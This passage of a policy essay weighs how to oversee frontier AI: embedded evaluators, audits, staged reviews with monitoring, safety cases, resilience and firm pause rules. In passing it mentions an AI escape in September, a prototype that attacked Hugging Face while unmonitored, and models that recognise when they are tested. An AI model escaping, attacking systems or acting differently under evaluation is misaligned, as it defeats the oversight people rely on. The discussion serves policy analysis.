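Regulators need reliable information from inside the companies they oversee. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for the industry to slow capability gains so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, he wanted each frontier company to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company followed its stated practices, and examine how it trained models as well as the finished products, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

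Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line highlighted in Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026). Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

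In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. As of early December, the clearest published example of deep access for evaluators was METR's study of Anthropic's research speed. Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence from the study, so an embedded evaluator may learn a great deal that the public never does.

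Regular audits would make such access more systematic. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. They say the leading developers should soon reach the second, which gives auditors more confidential information and makes them rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do the work that the top two levels require. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the proposal's many contributors.

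Auditors would also state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding when those assumptions no longer held. They would review slow-changing matters such as company governance at regular intervals, add reviews after releases or serious incidents, and use automated checks for anything that changes daily.

Permanent access can shorten the time a fault goes unnoticed. Suppose a company has 20 systems and embedded evaluators inspect one each week in rotation. They would find a new fault after about ten weeks on average, while a yearly audit of all 20 would find it after about six months. This difference could matter in practice, since Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms for eleven months.

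Evaluators who depend on a company for access and fees may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues propose to protect auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These measures would help, but auditors who find a serious problem still need someone with the authority to act on it.

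As next steps, Amodei proposed agreements on safety standards and the pace of progress, first among companies in democracies and then worldwide. If capability doubled every eight months instead of every four, the required safety margin in the earlier example would fall from 9.5 to about 4.4. Slower progress therefore makes every threshold safer, even if nobody knows exactly where the danger lies.

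Companies cannot easily slow down together without government help, partly because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman and Elon Musk backed pacing without fully endorsing Amodei's plan. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

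### Reviews at each stage and constant monitoring

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described a different approach that divides a model's life into three stages. During research, staff contain the model in isolated environments. For internal use, they test its alignment and closely monitor its behaviour. Before public release, they add protection against misuse and misaligned behaviour on a large scale. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage.

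This proposal addresses a weakness of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which tied most tests to planned deployments. It also lets staff catch dangers that their tests missed, because monitoring covers what a model actually does. The main objection is that the company reviewing the model also wants to release it. Outside evaluators could check the reviews, so this proposal and embedded evaluation work better together.

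Monitoring still needs thresholds, and OpenAI used one to decide which models to monitor and another to decide when to pause an activity. Its August monitoring duty applied to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that staff had to pause an activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security violation was false.

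The second threshold is easier to justify than one based on a prediction about a model's abilities, because it responds to something that may already be going wrong. But it works only if companies obey it. If the rule applied to the September escape and California's allegation of a two-hour delay is correct, OpenAI took four times as long as the rule allowed.

The company also chooses how sensitive the alarm is. If staff receive 200 serious alerts a week and clear 95 per cent of them in time, the other ten would each require a pause in work. Making the alarm less sensitive could halve the number of pauses, but some real problems would no longer set it off. A company under pressure to finish a model would have a strong reason to make that change, and outsiders might never hear of it.

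### Arguing that a step is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use or step. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. In its September guidelines for training runs, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

Safety cases change what happens when the evidence is unclear. In the earlier example of a biology test, a model that passed had a 61 per cent chance of being dangerous. A rule that restricts models only when the chance of danger is at least 80 per cent would let the developer carry on. The developer would have to stop if it needed a safety case showing that the chance was below 5 per cent. This would be true even if the model had failed the test, because the chance of danger would still be 11 per cent. A safety case therefore works better than an ordinary capability trigger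 when the evidence is unclear, but the reviewer still has to choose the 5 per cent limit.

A fair objection to safety cases is that a developer may produce a long, persuasive document about a system nobody understands. OpenAI doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve. A written argument does give independent reviewers specific claims to challenge, which partly answers the objection, provided the reviewers are able to reject the case.

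The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. They also include triggers. Developers should set "blocking thresholds" for signs that a model recognises when someone is testing it, and a monitoring system should be able to pause a training run automatically.

Safety cases can also miss accumulated risk if reviewers judge each step separately. Suppose they approve 50 steps, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 5 per cent, although every step met a strict limit. To prevent this, somebody would have to cap the total risk across all the steps, and probably across all developers.

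### Preparing society to absorb harm

Governments can also prepare for dangerous abilities to spread. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when an ability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes widely available. During that time, hospitals can strengthen their computer systems, for example, and health agencies can get better at detecting outbreaks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly favour policies that make society more resilient, because such policies are useful under very different forecasts of AI progress.

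The buffer's length is uncertain. If training costs fall threefold each year, an ability that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $11 million in two years. But other developers can catch up much sooner, as DeepSeek did when it published R1 about four months after OpenAI first released a version of o1.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a similar "defender's window" in cybersecurity. OpenAI wants governments to help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers gain wide access to the same abilities. The company has a commercial interest in supplying the defenders, but much of its advice concerns old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance, and fixing those would help against human attackers too.

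Resilience is least useful where one failure could be catastrophic or where attackers have a lasting advantage. A hospital can restore its computers from a backup, but no preparation can reverse the deaths from an engineered pandemic. Supporters can reply that better ventilation and faster vaccine production would still reduce deaths, and would also help against natural outbreaks. Resilience is therefore useful alongside controls on AI companies, but would not adequately replace them.

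It also fits gradual disempowerment only partly, because the institutions that would have to do the adapting are among those at risk. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI "delegates" that could argue for people's interests at the speed of other AI systems. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They expect direct limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, since countries that adopt them may lose economic power to countries that don't.

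### Nothing forces a halt

The strongest objection to replacing thresholds with continuous oversight is that a company can report regularly, admit evaluators and monitor its models, then continue despite what everyone has learned. Without a line fixed in advance, each new piece of bad news leads to another discussion among people who may have billions of dollars at stake. The delays at Silicon Valley Bank support this objection.

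In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them. This only partly supports the demand for fixed lines. Some of those commitments, including Anthropic's promise to pause, were themselves lines fixed in advance, but a company can move a line if nobody else has the power to enforce it.

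Developers and governments have also halted work without a capability threshold. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident, and decided for itself when to resume. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, a government can stop a model without first defining danger. But a developer cannot prepare to meet criteria it has never seen, and the public cannot tell whether officials blocked a model for safety or political reasons.

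### Standing duties with a few firm stops

Several proposals therefore combine continuous oversight with the power to stop a model's use. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for laws that require regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei also wants compulsory outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Officials would still have to define "unacceptable", but a company could no longer decide alone whether its model met that definition.

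*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from GovAI, focuses on who would have to pause. Its four versions range from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. A careful developer would then not fall behind by pausing alone, but a rival's failed test would also stop its work. Developers would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds, so the scheme needs thresholds for both pausing and resuming.

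OpenAI's proposal of late November also combines thresholds with continuing duties. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the limits on superhuman AI could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. This would avoid permanently banning a level of capability that may later prove safe, but how strict the limits are would depend on how strictly people judge those improvements. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

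A firm stop can also depend on the state of the safeguards rather than the model's abilities. A law could require a developer to stop using a frontier model whenever its monitoring is off, a serious alarm remains unresolved or evaluators lose their access. Two assessors could usually agree on whether any of these had happened. Such a rule would have applied to the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, which was running without the relevant monitoring. It would also have applied to Anthropic's contractor platforms if it had included a similar condition for misuse filters. In both cases, someone would have had to notice the gap, which is a good reason to combine such stops with embedded evaluators.

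These stops would do little about gradual disempowerment, since every company could comply while people lost influence. To address that, a government could tie modest, automatic responses to a society-wide indicator. If labour's share of national income fell below 55 per cent, for instance, a tax on AI revenue could rise by one percentage point for each further point lost. The response would grow with the problem, and nobody would have to claim that 55 per cent marked the start of a catastrophe. But if the government paid the proceeds to citizens who no longer earned wages, it would increase their dependence on the state, which Kulveit and colleagues worry about.
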